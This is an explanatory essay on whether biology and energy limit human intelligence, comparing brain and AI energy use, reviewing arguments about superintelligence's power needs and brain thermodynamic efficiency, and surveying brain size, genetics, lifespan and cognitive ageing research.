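Modern people could eat enough to fuel a brain that used more energy. Lennie estimates that ten times as many pulses would somewhat more than double the energy use of the cortex, which accounts for 44 per cent of the brain's total. The brain would need another 9 or 10 watts, or roughly 200 kilocalories a day, about as much as in two slices of bread. Getting rid of the extra heat might be harder. Sandberg points out in *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) that the blood has little spare capacity for cooling a 20-watt brain,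 because it arrives at body temperature.

More brain activity would not necessarily improve thought. During an epileptic seizure, large numbers of neurons fire together, and the person may lose consciousness. Nobody has doubled a healthy brain's energy supply to see what would happen, so it's uncertain whether the fixed supply limits thinking today. If it does, removing the limit would require redesigning the brain rather than improving the diet.

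### Training a model and raising a child

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, compared the energy needs of people and machines at a summit in India in February 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*, quotes him as saying that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human", citing 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time. Altman thought it fair to compare the energy a person uses to answer a question with the energy a trained model uses to do the same. By that measure, he said, AI had probably already caught up with people.

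Raising a person to age 20 takes roughly 17.5 megawatt-hours of food energy, since a human body uses about 100 watts and 20 years contain about 175,000 hours. The brain uses about a fifth of that, or 3.5 megawatt-hours. Both figures are rough, because children use less energy than adults but their brains take a larger share of it. They also exclude the energy used to grow, sell and cook the food.

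Training a large language model takes far more energy than raising a person. Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3.1 model (2024) took 30.84 million chip-hours, on chips that each draw up to 700 watts. At full power, that is about 21.6 gigawatt-hours, excluding cooling, which is enough to raise more than 1,200 people. The research organisation Epoch AI (2025) estimated that xAI's later Grok 4 took about 310 gigawatt-hours, enough to raise nearly 18,000 people.

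But a trained model can answer questions for millions of people, whereas an upbringing produces one person. If training a model takes 310 gigawatt-hours and it answers a million questions, each answer's share of that energy is 310 kilowatt-hours. If it answers a billion questions a day for a year, the share falls to 0.85 watt-hours.

Running the model takes additional energy. In June 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman said the average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, and later that summer Google reported 0.24 for a typical text question to Gemini. Both figures come from the companies, and long answers can use much more. A task that needed a hundred times Altman's figure would use 34 watt-hours, as much as a human body uses in about 20 minutes.

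If running the model takes 0.34 watt-hours per answer and its training adds 0.85, each answer uses about 1.2 watt-hours. The 17.5 megawatt-hours used in a person's upbringing can likewise be spread over 80,000 hours of work, or 40 years at 2,000 hours a year, which comes to 219 watt-hours for each hour worked. Adding the 100 watt-hours the body uses during that hour gives 319, or about 5.3 watt-hours a minute. The model would then use less energy than a person on any question that takes the person more than about 14 seconds.

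Altman also mentioned the roughly 100 billion people whose lives and discoveries led up to today's humans. Including them doesn't help his comparison, because language models learn from what those people wrote, so the energy they used would count towards producing a model as well as a person.

Gizmodo's *Sam Altman* reports that people on social media called Altman's remarks "dystopian" and "deeply antisocial and antihuman". One objection is that nobody feeds a child to get answers out of the adult. People eat to live, and their lives matter whether or not they answer questions. This objection is moral, but it also affects the energy comparison. Someone who gives a question to a model still eats, so the model's electricity is used in addition to the food. The person saves only the extra energy that concentrating would have taken.

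The result therefore depends on how much of a person's energy use one attributes to the answer. The table leaves out training and upbringing and shows how long a person could work on a question before using the 0.34 watt-hours of a ChatGPT query:

| Energy counted for the person | Power | Time to use 0.34 watt-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Extra energy for concentrating | 0.85 watts | 24 minutes |
| Whole brain | 17 watts | 72 seconds |
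| Whole body | 100 watts | 12 seconds |

The top row is the relevant one for estimating how much more energy the world will use if people pass their questions to models. By that measure, most quick questions will take more energy to answer with a model. The other rows are better for comparing the efficiency of brains and models as devices, and by those measures Altman's claim is plausible for questions that a model answers well.

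### Whether energy rules out superintelligence

Stiefel and Coggan's argument that present-day chips use too much energy for superintelligence relies on a much less favourable comparison. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, the published version of their preprint, multiply four numbers:

power needed = power of one brain × *f* × *G* × *s*

The calculation assumes that one human brain uses 12 watts. The factor *f* is how many times more power a computer needs than a brain to do the same computation. *G* is the number of human brains that the machine has to match, and *s* is the factor by which it must exceed them. The calculation uses 3 for *s* because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human one.

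The value of *f* comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in great biological detail. Simulating one second of activity in 10 million neurons took a supercomputer more than 8 hours at 270 kilowatts. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating one at that speed would take 2.7 gigawatts, and the simulation would have to run about 30,000 times faster to match a real brain. From this, Stiefel and Coggan calculate an *f* of 2.7 × 10¹³. Their inputs give a value about four times lower, though this makes little difference to a result so large. The discrepancy arises because 2.7 gigawatts is 225 million times 12 watts, not the 900 million times they use.

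To surpass a single person, the machine would need 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. To surpass all 8 billion people together, it would need 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, about 2 per cent of the sun's output. In the preprint, Stiefel and Coggan had used 8 million people instead of 8 billion, reasoning that perhaps 1 per cent of people plan and coordinate human activities and spend a tenth of their lives doing so. This and a different simulation speed made the preprint's main result 100 times lower.

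Stiefel and Coggan invite readers to try other values, but claim that any reasonable ones will give a power requirement far beyond that of a large industrial country. One counterexample uses the median estimate Sandberg cites for the brain, 10¹⁸ operations per second. The supercomputer Frontier, which Stiefel and Coggan also mention, performs 1.685 × 10¹⁸ operations per second on 21 megawatts, so it could match that estimate with about 12.5 megawatts. This makes *f* about 1 million. A machine three times as capable as one person would then need about 37 megawatts, a tiny fraction of a country's electricity.

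Other estimates of the brain's computing power give very different answers. At 10²² operations per second, a figure Sandberg once chose to be on the safe side, the same machine would need about a third of US capacity. Calculating energy use from an assumed number of operations "will give you any answer you want", Sandberg remarked in reply to the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who had claimed that a computer with the abilities of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts. At the average efficiency of computers then in use, that much power would support 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, more than most estimates of what the brain does.

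### Why the brain may be a poor guide to the energy needs of AI

Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine needn't copy the brain's structure, but argue that it would have to do the same amount of computation. They say a neuron does far more than the simple units of an artificial network, because its genes, proteins and internal chemistry all affect how it responds. In their view, the energy problem would remain even if leaving out biological detail made a machine 1,000 times more efficient. They also don't count success in limited areas, such as writing text, as evidence that machines can match human intelligence with less energy.

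A detailed simulation is a poor measure of how much computation a task requires. Simulating every atom in a pocket calculator would take a supercomputer a very long time, even though addition requires little computation. Some of the chemistry in a neuron keeps the cell alive and some may help the brain think, and Stiefel and Coggan's *f* includes the computation needed to simulate both.

Sandberg argues that the energy a task takes depends on the level at which a system carries it out. A computer can sort a list of a thousand items in microseconds, while a person needs about an hour. If the computer draws 100 watts for 100 microseconds, it uses a hundredth of a joule. A 20-watt brain uses 72,000 joules in an hour, over seven million times as much. A person has to sort the list through slow, deliberate steps that each involve huge numbers of neurons, whereas the computer works on the items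 directly, so the difference doesn't mean the brain is badly built.

Using a simpler model of a neuron can also save computation. Sandberg compares a detailed model of how a neuron fires, which needs about 1,200 operations for each millisecond of simulated time, with a simpler one by Eugene Izhikevich that reproduces much the same behaviour with 13. Specialised chips could reduce energy use by another factor of 10 to 100. Artificial networks can also use methods that brains probably can't use directly, such as backpropagation, which traces errors back through a network to work out how to adjust each connection.

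None of this shows that AI will use little energy. Sandberg concludes only that the brain proves a certain level of efficiency is possible, and that other systems might do the same mental tasks with much more or much less energy. Nobody can say which until people understand intelligence better. Stiefel and Coggan could still be right about abilities that machines have not yet matched, but their assumption that there are no shortcuts becomes less plausible with each demanding task that a model does using only a few watt-hours.

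Energy could still limit how many digital minds there are. If each one needed Frontier's 12.5 megawatts to match a brain, the generating capacity of the United States could run fewer than 100,000 of them. That would rule out a collective superintelligence with billions of members, but not a single mind of higher quality. If each mind instead drew as much power as a ChatGPT query that uses 0.34 watt-hours over ten seconds, or about 120 watts, the same power stations could run 10 billion.

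## Whether the human brain is close to the limit of what biology allows

When Rees suggested that human brains may be near the limits of chemistry and metabolism, he could have meant several things. The human brain might do about as much computation per watt as physics allows, it might be the best brain that evolution could have given a primate, or it might be the best possible mind. Evidence for one of these claims is often no evidence for the others. For example, a brain could be very energy-efficient without being the most capable mind possible.

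### What goes wrong as brains grow

Adding neurons does not necessarily make a brain smarter. A cow's brain is well over 100 times the size of a mouse's, but Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* points out that the cow is no smarter. The reasons include the brain's wiring and the extra routine work that comes with a bigger body, such as controlling more muscle and monitoring more skin.

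A neuron sends its pulses along a fibre called an axon. Bigger brains have longer axons, so signals take longer to arrive. They take more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles the energy it uses and speeds up its signals by only about 40 per cent. At that rate, doubling the speed would require an axon four times as wide, which would use four times the energy and take up sixteen times the space, because a fibre's volume grows with the square of its width. The extra volume would push neurons further apart, making the axons longer still.

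Large brains are divided into specialised regions with few long connections between them. This saves space but probably has a drawback. Emiliano Santarnecchi and colleagues (2014) found that people whose brain regions communicate through fewer intermediate areas tend to have higher IQs. Edward Bullmore and colleagues (2009) found a similar pattern for working memory, though in only 29 people.

Smaller neurons would shorten the distances, and primates have partly evolved this way, since most of their cortical neurons stay small in species with larger brains. Humans have about 86 billion neurons in a 1.4-kilogram brain, whereas a rodent with that many would need a 45-kilogram brain.

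But neurons can't shrink indefinitely. They produce pulses by opening ion channels, tiny gates in their membranes, and heat alone can open a gate by accident. In a thick axon this makes no difference, because many other gates stay shut. An axon 150 to 200 nanometres wide has so few gates that a single accidental opening can set off a pulse. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that the brain's thinnest axons probably send about six accidental pulses a second, and that slightly thinner ones would send more than 100. Six a second is higher than the average firing rate given by either Lennie or Quanta Magazine, so presumably only a small share of axons are this noisy.

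Channel noise is one limit that comes from living tissue. Stiffer channels would be less noisy but take more energy to open. Transistors also become erratic when they get small enough, but by 2015 engineers were making chips with features 14 nanometres across, less than a tenth of the width at which axons fail. Even so, Laughlin doubts that there is a hard limit on what brains can do. He expects each improvement to be less worthwhile than the last.

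The long-finned pilot whale may have more cortical neurons than humans do. Mortensen and colleagues (2014) estimated that it has about 37 billion. *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex* gives humans about 16 billion and, contrary to that estimate, calls this the highest number in any mammal. If the whale estimate is right, the human number isn't a biological maximum, though a pilot whale can carry a much larger brain than a person can.

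### Feeding a larger brain

Each extra neuron also needs food. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, found that a brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons. Each one needs about 6 × 10⁻⁹ kilocalories a day, so a human brain needs:

8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons × 6 × 10⁻⁹ kcal ≈ 516 kcal a day

In *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012) combined this energy requirement with estimates of how much food primates of different sizes obtain per hour. They calculated that a person living on raw food, as other primates do, would have to spend more than nine hours a day feeding. Great apes already spend up to eight. They concluded that apes can't get enough food to sustain both a huge body and as many neurons as a human has, and that human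 ancestors escaped this trade-off by cooking, which makes food easier to digest.

Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues (2016), in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*, dispute this. Apart from a small correction for the weight of the brain, they put an animal's daily energy need at

103 × (body mass in kg)^0.75 + 6 × 10⁻⁹ × (number of neurons)

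A 70-kilogram person needs roughly 3,000 kilocalories a day, about 2,490 for the body and 516 for the brain. Gathering that much would take twelve hours at 250 kilocalories an hour, but six at 500. The answer therefore depends mostly on how many kilocalories people could gather in an hour. The 2012 calculation took its rates from ten species that live largely on plants, whereas early humans may have eaten much more meat and fat.

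In this equation, adding neurons also takes little energy compared with adding body mass. Cornélio and colleagues calculate that a gorilla that slimmed from 110 to 100 kilograms could support 60 billion neurons instead of 33 billion on the same diet. They add that the oldest clear evidence of controlled fire is about 790,000 years old, by which time some human ancestors had brains nearly twice the size of earlier ones. Older hearths may not have survived, so the dating is weaker evidence than the arithmetic.

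Even if scarce food kept ancestral brains small, most people today could eat the extra kilocalories, about 516 a day, that a brain with twice as many neurons would need.

### Size at birth

According to *Take it to the limit*, a newborn human's brain is only 28 per cent as large as its mother's, compared with an average of 43 per cent in other primates. The traditional explanation, called the "obstetrical dilemma", is that a woman's pelvis has to be wide enough for a baby's head but narrow enough for efficient walking, so the baby has to be born while its head is still small. Holly Dunsworth and colleagues (2012) proposed instead that birth comes when the growing fetus needs nearly as much energy as its mother can supply.

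Some evidence counts against the idea that the pelvis limits brain growth before birth. *Squatting, pelvic morphology and a reconsideration of childbirth difficulties* describes experiments by Anna Warrener and colleagues in which women moved as efficiently as men despite having slightly wider pelvises. Dunsworth and colleagues also point out that human pregnancy is longer than expected for a primate of human size, which is odd if the pelvis cuts it short.

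Other evidence supports the older view. *Dynamic finite-element simulations reveal early origin of complex human birth pattern* simulates births in australopithecines, early human relatives that walked upright and had brains about the size of an ape's. Their pelvises were on average too narrow for babies whose brains were as developed at birth as those of great apes. *There is an obstetrical dilemma* accepts that human pregnancy is not unusually short but argues that the tight fit probably still influenced its length. *Humans as inverted bats* argues that researchers have wrongly treated some of the explanations as rivals, since a mother's energy supply could explain when birth happens while evolution explains why her pelvis is so narrow.

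Both explanations concern the size of a newborn's brain, not an adult's. A newborn's brain is 28 per cent of its adult size, so a larger adult brain could come from more growth in childhood. Caesarean sections also let doctors deliver babies whose heads don't fit through the pelvis. They wouldn't help if the limit is the mother's energy supply, but then the baby could do more of its growing after birth, fed on milk.

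### Brain volume and test scores

People with larger brains tend to score only slightly higher on intelligence tests, which suggests that size is not the main limit on human intelligence. Gideon Nave and colleagues (2019) used brain scans from about 13,600 people in UK Biobank, a large health database, and found a correlation of 0.19 between total brain volume and scores on a reasoning test, where 0 would mean no link and 1 a perfect one. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues (2022) combined 86 studies covering more than 26,000 people and found a correlation in the mid-0.20s with most reasonable ways of analysing the data.

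Squaring these correlations shows that brain volume statistically accounts for 3.6 per cent of the variation in IQ if the correlation is 0.19, and 6.25 per cent if it is 0.25. Someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would be expected to score about 3 or 4 IQ points above average. Among people with the same brain volume, IQs would still have a standard deviation of about 14.5 points instead of 15.

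Most of the differences between people must therefore come from something other than size, so a human brain could probably improve a lot without getting larger. These correlations are much weaker evidence about what a brain twice as large would do, because human brains don't vary nearly that much. They also don't prove that size causes any of the difference. Good nutrition in childhood, for example, could improve both brain growth and test scores.

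### Why evolution did not make people cleverer

Some changes that improve memory look surprisingly simple. In 1999 Ya-Ping Tang and colleagues made mice learn better by increasing the amount of one part of a receptor, a molecule that receives chemical signals at synapses. Evolutionary psychologists find this puzzling because, if such a small change were good for an animal, a mutation should have produced it long ago and spread. They infer that intelligence has hidden drawbacks, and that people who try to enhance it will encounter them.

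One cost is that more of an ability can make someone worse at the very task it is meant for. Suppose a person works through short puzzles, and switching to a new one takes 5 seconds. After *t* seconds on a puzzle, they have earned a share 1 − e^(−0.6*t*) of its points. Their average rate is

(1 − e^(−0.6*t*)) / (*t* + 5)

points per second. This is highest, at about 0.104, when they give each puzzle 2.9 seconds. Someone who gives up after 1 second earns only 0.075, and someone who persists for 10 seconds earns 0.067. A drug that prolongs concentration would help the first person but harm anyone who already switches at the right time. Real drugs sometimes show this pattern. Delia Randall and colleagues (2005) found that modafinil, which keeps people awake and alert, improved performance only among volunteers with lower IQs.

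Improving one ability can also damage another. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied Solomon Shereshevskii, a man with a seemingly unlimited memory who complained that he was bad at remembering faces. He noticed every change of expression, so the same face kept looking different. This is only one case, though, and his unusual memory may not have caused his trouble with faces.

Bostrom and Sandberg (2009) turned the puzzle into a test for proposed enhancements, which they called the evolutionary optimality challenge. Anyone who proposes an enhancement should explain why people haven't already evolved it. They describe three kinds of good answer:

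- **Changed trade-offs.** A trait that was too expensive for hunter-gatherers may be affordable now. A brain that needs 516 extra kilocalories a day could be fatal in a famine but no trouble near a supermarket.
- **Different goals.** Evolution favours whatever leaves more surviving descendants, while people also want to understand physics. A mutation that made someone a brilliant mathematician but left them with fewer children would tend to disappear.
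- **Designs out of reach.** Evolution works by small steps, each of which has to survive. In the human eye, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they exit. Octopuses have no such blind spot, but no series of small, useful changes is likely to turn a human eye around.

Given these answers, the evolutionary argument is still some reason to doubt that simple drugs could improve human cognition, since a mutation could often have had the same effect. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that brains that need modern food or medicine could perform better, and hardly any reason to doubt that machines could, since engineers can redesign them from scratch.

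### What genetic variation shows

People differ genetically in ways that affect intelligence, so evolution is unlikely to have made everyone as clever as possible. Twin studies suggest that genes account for about half or more of the variation in adults' test scores, at least in rich countries. Jeanne Savage and colleagues (2018) searched the DNA of about 270,000 people and found 205 regions linked to intelligence, almost all with tiny effects. New mutations also arise in every generation, and selection removes slightly harmful ones so slowly that everybody carries some.

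Because so many variants matter, nobody has anything close to the best combination. Imagine 1,000 places in the genome where a person has an even chance of inheriting a helpful variant from each parent. The number of helpful variants a person has would then follow the same distribution as the number of heads in 2,000 coin tosses, with an average of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 22. The highest number among 8 billion people would be about 1,140. Someone with all 2,000 would be about 45 standard deviations above the average.

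Intelligence probably would not rise by that much, because the calculation assumes that the benefits add up without interfering with one another. But breeders have moved some traits far beyond their original range. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised chickens from a 1957 breed and a 2005 breed in the same conditions. At eight weeks, the older breed weighed 0.9 kilograms on average and the newer one 4.2. Fast-growing chickens also tend to have bad legs and weak hearts, so the example supports both the optimists and those who warn about trade-offs.

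Savage and colleagues found that genetic variants linked to higher intelligence test scores tended to go with a lower risk of Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia but a higher risk of autism. This is some evidence against the idea that every gain in intelligence must make people less healthy.

Biology probably allows people cleverer than any now alive, but producing them through genetic selection or editing would be very slow. Parents who use IVF could in principle choose the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence. Carl Shulman and Bostrom (2014) estimated that picking the best of ten would add about 11.5 IQ points on average if genetic predictions were very good. With the predictors available a few years later, Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019) estimated a gain of about 2.5 points. Larger gains would require selection over several generations or safe editing of hundreds of genes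 at once, which nobody can do yet. Even then, each child would take about two decades to grow up, while AI developers release new models every few months.

### Whether the brain is close to the limits of energy efficiency

Another argument that the brain is near its limit comes from physics. Erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of energy as heat, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At body temperature this minimum, called the Landauer limit, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

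Estimates of how close the brain comes to this limit vary widely. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the brain about a million times above it, while *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a factor of 1.26. The first assumes that a 20-watt brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations a second and compares each with erasing one bit. The second assumes 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, counts 128 bits for each, and attributes only 3 watts to computing and communication. These choices account for the whole disagreement. The 3-watt figure looks too low, since Jamadar and colleagues found that signalling takes most of the energy in grey matter. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) argues that such comparisons are meaningful only when researchers state these conventions.

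The best-known argument that the brain is efficient is Jacob Cannell's blog post *Brain Efficiency* (2022). It disputes a view that Cannell attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the brain uses about a million times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum for its computation. If the brain is that inefficient, computers could keep improving for a long time after they match it. If it is already near the limit, computers that match it would have little room left to improve, and a sudden leap past human ability would be less likely.

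Cannell notes that a signal with only the Landauer energy is useless, because random heat would flip it about half the time. He puts a reliable bit at about 1 electronvolt, roughly 50 times that energy. He then treats a wire or axon as a chain of segments about a nanometre long, each of which uses 1 electronvolt to pass a bit along. Across all the brain's wiring, this comes to about 1 watt, or 0.1 watts if the signals can be less reliable.

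Synapses also need energy. Cannell compares the work of a precise synapse to multiplying two numbers, and estimates that each operation takes 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, based on about 100,000 charged particles at 0.1 electronvolts each. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, the synapses need at least 0.16 watts. Cannell assumes 10 watts are available to the brain, and concludes that it is within about a factor of ten of the limit for a brain of its size. He also thinks these energy needs explain why neurons are slow, since a similar device would use 10 kilowatts if it ran a thousand times faster and 10 megawatts if it ran a million times faster.

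*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply on the same forum, objects that physics doesn't require most of this energy use. A machine can recover much of the energy that makes a bit reliable. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally takes a minimum of about 0.32 electronvolts, thousands of times less than Cannell's figure. Moving a bit doesn't have to take energy either, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, which turn the energy of each bit into heat, and agreed that he should say so more carefully.

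The disagreement led to a prize contest, which *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* describes. Steven Byrnes, one of the winners, rejected the picture of a wire as a chain of segments. On a short wire in a chip, the voltage rises everywhere at practically the same time, so no segment has to copy a bit from its neighbour. Another contestant tested Cannell's bound on a real cable, 100 metres long. With 1 watt going in, the cable loses 0.906 watts as heat and can carry up to 160 billion bits a second, so the loss is:

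0.906 W ÷ (1.6 × 10¹¹ bits/s × 100,000 mm) ≈ 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per bit per millimetre

This is less than a hundredth of Cannell's lower bound for wires. The cable is about an inch thick, too thick to wire a brain or a chip, but it shows that the bound isn't a law of physics. The contest's organiser, a self-described layman who had once given a talk on Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it.

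The critics have the stronger argument about physics. But Cannell's estimate may still be a fair guide to what engineers can do with conventional chips, because devices that recover their energy are hard to build and few people work on them.

### What an efficient brain would leave open

Even if Cannell is right about energy, machines could still surpass people by using more of it. A machine that needed 1,000 times the brain's 20 watts would draw 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $2 an hour, less than the minimum wage in most rich countries. Cannell himself expected that people who worked out what is still unknown about the brain could run artificial minds on about a kilowatt each, and that the world could power billions of them. He doesn't claim that human intelligence is an upper limit.

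His case for efficient circuits also rests mainly on tasks such as vision, which animals have needed for hundreds of millions of years. He grants that brains are probably inefficient at newer tasks such as multiplying large numbers, but he leaves out the methods of reasoning that people learn, which matter a great deal in science. A student who knows algebra can solve problems that brilliant ancient mathematicians could not, with a brain that uses no more power than theirs did.

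Power use can't explain the differences in ability between people. All healthy adults run their brains on roughly the same power and the same kind of tissue, yet some solve problems that others can't solve after years of trying. The limit for a human-sized brain is at least as high as the ability of the most able person so far, but nobody has found a way to calculate it.

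## Lifespan, ageing and the time it takes to learn

Even the most able people have had only a few decades to use their ability. Years of study delay the start of a working life, ageing weakens some abilities long before death, and death ends the work altogether. Lifting one of these limits may do little about the others. For example, a drug that postponed death to 150 without slowing mental decline would mostly add years of retirement, and it wouldn't help anyone make their first discovery sooner.

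### How long people can live

The longest life on record is that of Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 at 122. Dong, Milholland and Vijg (2016), in *Evidence for a limit to human lifespan*, argued that people are unlikely to live much longer than that. The age of the oldest people to die had risen quickly since the 1970s but stopped rising around 1995. *Maximum Human Lifespan Has Already Been Reached, Einstein Researchers Conclude* (2016), from Albert Einstein College of Medicine, gives the team's estimates of 115 years for the average maximum lifespan and less than 1 in 10,000 for the chance that anyone in the world will reach 125 in a given year.

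One unusually long life can distort a trend in record ages. *The dynamic upper limit of human lifespan* (2017) found that the oldest age at death had fallen since 1995, but the fall was no longer statistically significant without Calment. Ages lower in each year's ranking, such as the second and third oldest, had risen.

In *The Plateau of Human Mortality*, Barbi, Lagona and colleagues (2018) looked at death rates instead of records. Through most of adult life, the risk of dying doubles about every eight years, a pattern called the Gompertz law. If the doubling continued, hardly anyone could survive long past 110. Barbi and colleagues used data on all 3,836 people in Italy aged 105 or over between 2009 and 2015, and found that their risk of dying no longer rose with age. People born in 1904 had a 47.5 per cent chance of dying each year after 105.

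Such plateaus can come from bad records. If a clerk lists some 95-year-olds as 105, the death rate at 105 will look too low, because 95-year-olds are less likely to die. *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* (2019) attributes much of the apparent levelling-off to errors. The Italian data are harder to dismiss, since officials obtained a certificate of death or survival for each person, and a birth certificate for anyone who reached 110. *Regularities in human mortality after age 105* (2021) found no rapid rise in risk after 105 in any of the populations it examined.

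A plateau means that no particular age is impossible, but it doesn't make very long lives likely. At Barbi and colleagues' rate, the chance that a 105-year-old lives another 17 years, to 122, is:

e^(−0.645 × 17) ≈ 1 in 58,000

About 70 million times as many people would have to reach 105 for someone to be as likely to reach 150 as someone now is to reach 122. Barbi and colleagues disagree with Dong and colleagues about whether lifespan has a fixed limit, but both groups' results therefore lead to much the same forecast for people who age as they do today. *Comment on "The plateau of human mortality"* (2018) uses the Italian data to argue that lives can't get much longer than 122 years unless medicine changes the rate of ageing itself.

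Most people die long before the record age, so life expectancy matters more to them. University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing* describes a 2024 analysis by S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues, who found that life expectancy in the longest-lived populations had risen by only six and a half years since 1990. According to sportärztezeitung's *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert*, the researchers think at most 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men are likely to reach 100. Olshansky argues that medicine has already prevented most early deaths, which leaves ageing as the main obstacle to longer lives. He calls this limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall", because treatments that slow ageing might overcome it.

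*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) also forecasts a slowdown. Among people born between 1900 and 1938, life expectancy in the best-performing countries rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. Had that continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. Six forecasting methods instead gave gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year for people born from 1939 to 2000, so no birth year in that period would average 100.

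More than half of this slowdown comes from deaths before the age of five, which are now so rare in rich countries that there are few left to prevent. This part of the slowdown is not evidence of a limit on adult lifespan. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) compared 450 regions of Western Europe and found that life expectancy has kept rising where people live longest. Between the 1990s and the 2010s, men's annual gains in life expectancy fell from 129 days to 59 in the regions with the shortest lives, but only from 90 to 77 in those with the longest. The overall slowdown was closely linked to deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, which suggests that many regions could still catch up.

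Preventing a death in infancy can add eighty years to that person's life, but it gives no extra time to people who would have grown up anyway. Most scientists in rich countries already outlive their careers, so lifespan alone is often not what limits their work. They would gain more from extra years in which they could still work well.

### Which abilities decline, and when

Mental abilities peak at different ages. *When Does Cognitive Functioning Peak?* (Hartshorne and Germine, 2015) combined results from 48,537 online volunteers with those of standard IQ and memory tests. Pacific Standard's *At What Age Does Your Brain Peak?* reports that speed at matching numbers to symbols peaked at about 19 or 20, and working memory between the mid-20s and mid-30s. People kept getting better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes until about 48, and vocabulary peaked in the late 60s or early 70s.

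Speed peaks early because it depends heavily on the physical condition of the brain. For example, the fatty insulation that helps nerve fibres carry signals quickly deteriorates with age. Vocabulary depends more on what a person has learned. Suppose a reader knows 30,000 words, and each year learns 500 new ones and forgets 1 per cent of those they know. They forget only 300 words in the first year, so their vocabulary grows, and it would level off only at 50,000, when they forget as many words as they learn. Eventually, damage to the brain slows learning and speeds up forgetting, and even vocabulary shrinks.

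Researchers who test people of different ages at the same time can mistake differences between generations for effects of ageing. A 70-year-old tested in 2015 grew up with different schools and jobs from a 20-year-old tested that year. *Cognitive Aging Revisited* (2025) uses scores from the latest version of a widely used IQ test and adjusts for education. Verbal skills peaked at 45 to 54 and stayed fairly stable until 70 to 74, but processing speed declined steadily from the youngest adults onwards.

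Studies that test the same people repeatedly avoid comparing different generations, but people can improve at a test just by retaking it. *Timing of cognitive decline onset and life-course trajectories* (2026) pooled three such studies with 14,389 adults. Scores for attention, language and other abilities besides memory began to fall in the early 30s, while memory did not clearly decline until after 50. *Longitudinal Modeling of Age-Dependent Latent Traits* puts the peak for memory of events at 28 and for working memory at 34. Neither paper supports a single peak age for all mental abilities. Their findings on memory may differ partly because the tests measure different things, and because memory can peak well before any decline is large enough to detect.

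A composite score can still have a peak, depending on what it includes. *Worried about turning 60?* (Gignac, 2025) describes an index of 16 traits that Gignac built with Marcin Zajenkowski from published studies. It includes reasoning and processing speed, but also emotional intelligence and personality traits such as conscientiousness, which peaks at around 65. The overall index peaks between 55 and 60. Gignac and Zajenkowski wanted to explain why careers often peak at that age although fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, peaks near 20.

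The index peaked in late midlife with both sets of weights tried, one that emphasised intelligence and the main personality traits and another that gave more credit to abilities such as financial literacy and moral reasoning. Older adults scored well below young adults with the first set and about the same with the second. PsyPost's *When do humans reach their psychological peak?* notes that most of the data compare different people of different ages and come from Western countries. The index is also meant to reflect success in life generally, so it is a poor guide to when someone is most likely to prove a theorem. Conscientiousness helps with proving theorems, but probably less than it helps with running a company.

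People lose mental speed during the same decades in which they accumulate knowledge, so nobody has the speed of a 20-year-old and the experience of a 60-year-old at once. Someone with both would probably outperform people of either age, and combining them may be a larger gain than any from postponing death. A machine doesn't face the same trade-off, because learning more doesn't slow its processor.

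### The burden of knowledge

People who want to make discoveries have to learn much of what others have discovered. The economist Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, argues that this takes longer as knowledge accumulates. Innovators can study for longer, which leaves them less time to innovate, or learn a narrower field, which means they need collaborators for work that extends beyond it. Jones tested six predictions of this theory on data about individual inventors and found evidence for each. He also thinks the theory explains why doctorates take longer and why more research comes from teams.

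*Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2008) reports that the average age at which Nobel laureates and other famous inventors did their best-known work rose by about six years during the twentieth century. The workforce also got older, which could have raised the average by itself. After accounting for this, Jones found that innovators had become much less productive when young. They typically began to produce major work at about 23 at the start of the century and at about 31 by its end, and they did not make up for the delay by producing more in later life.

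If a scientist does original work until 60, starting at 31 instead of 23 shortens their productive career from 37 years to 29, a loss of about 22 per cent. Jones points out that the loss is worse if people have the most raw ability when they are young. According to the test results above, people think fastest during the lost years, though they do not yet know the most.

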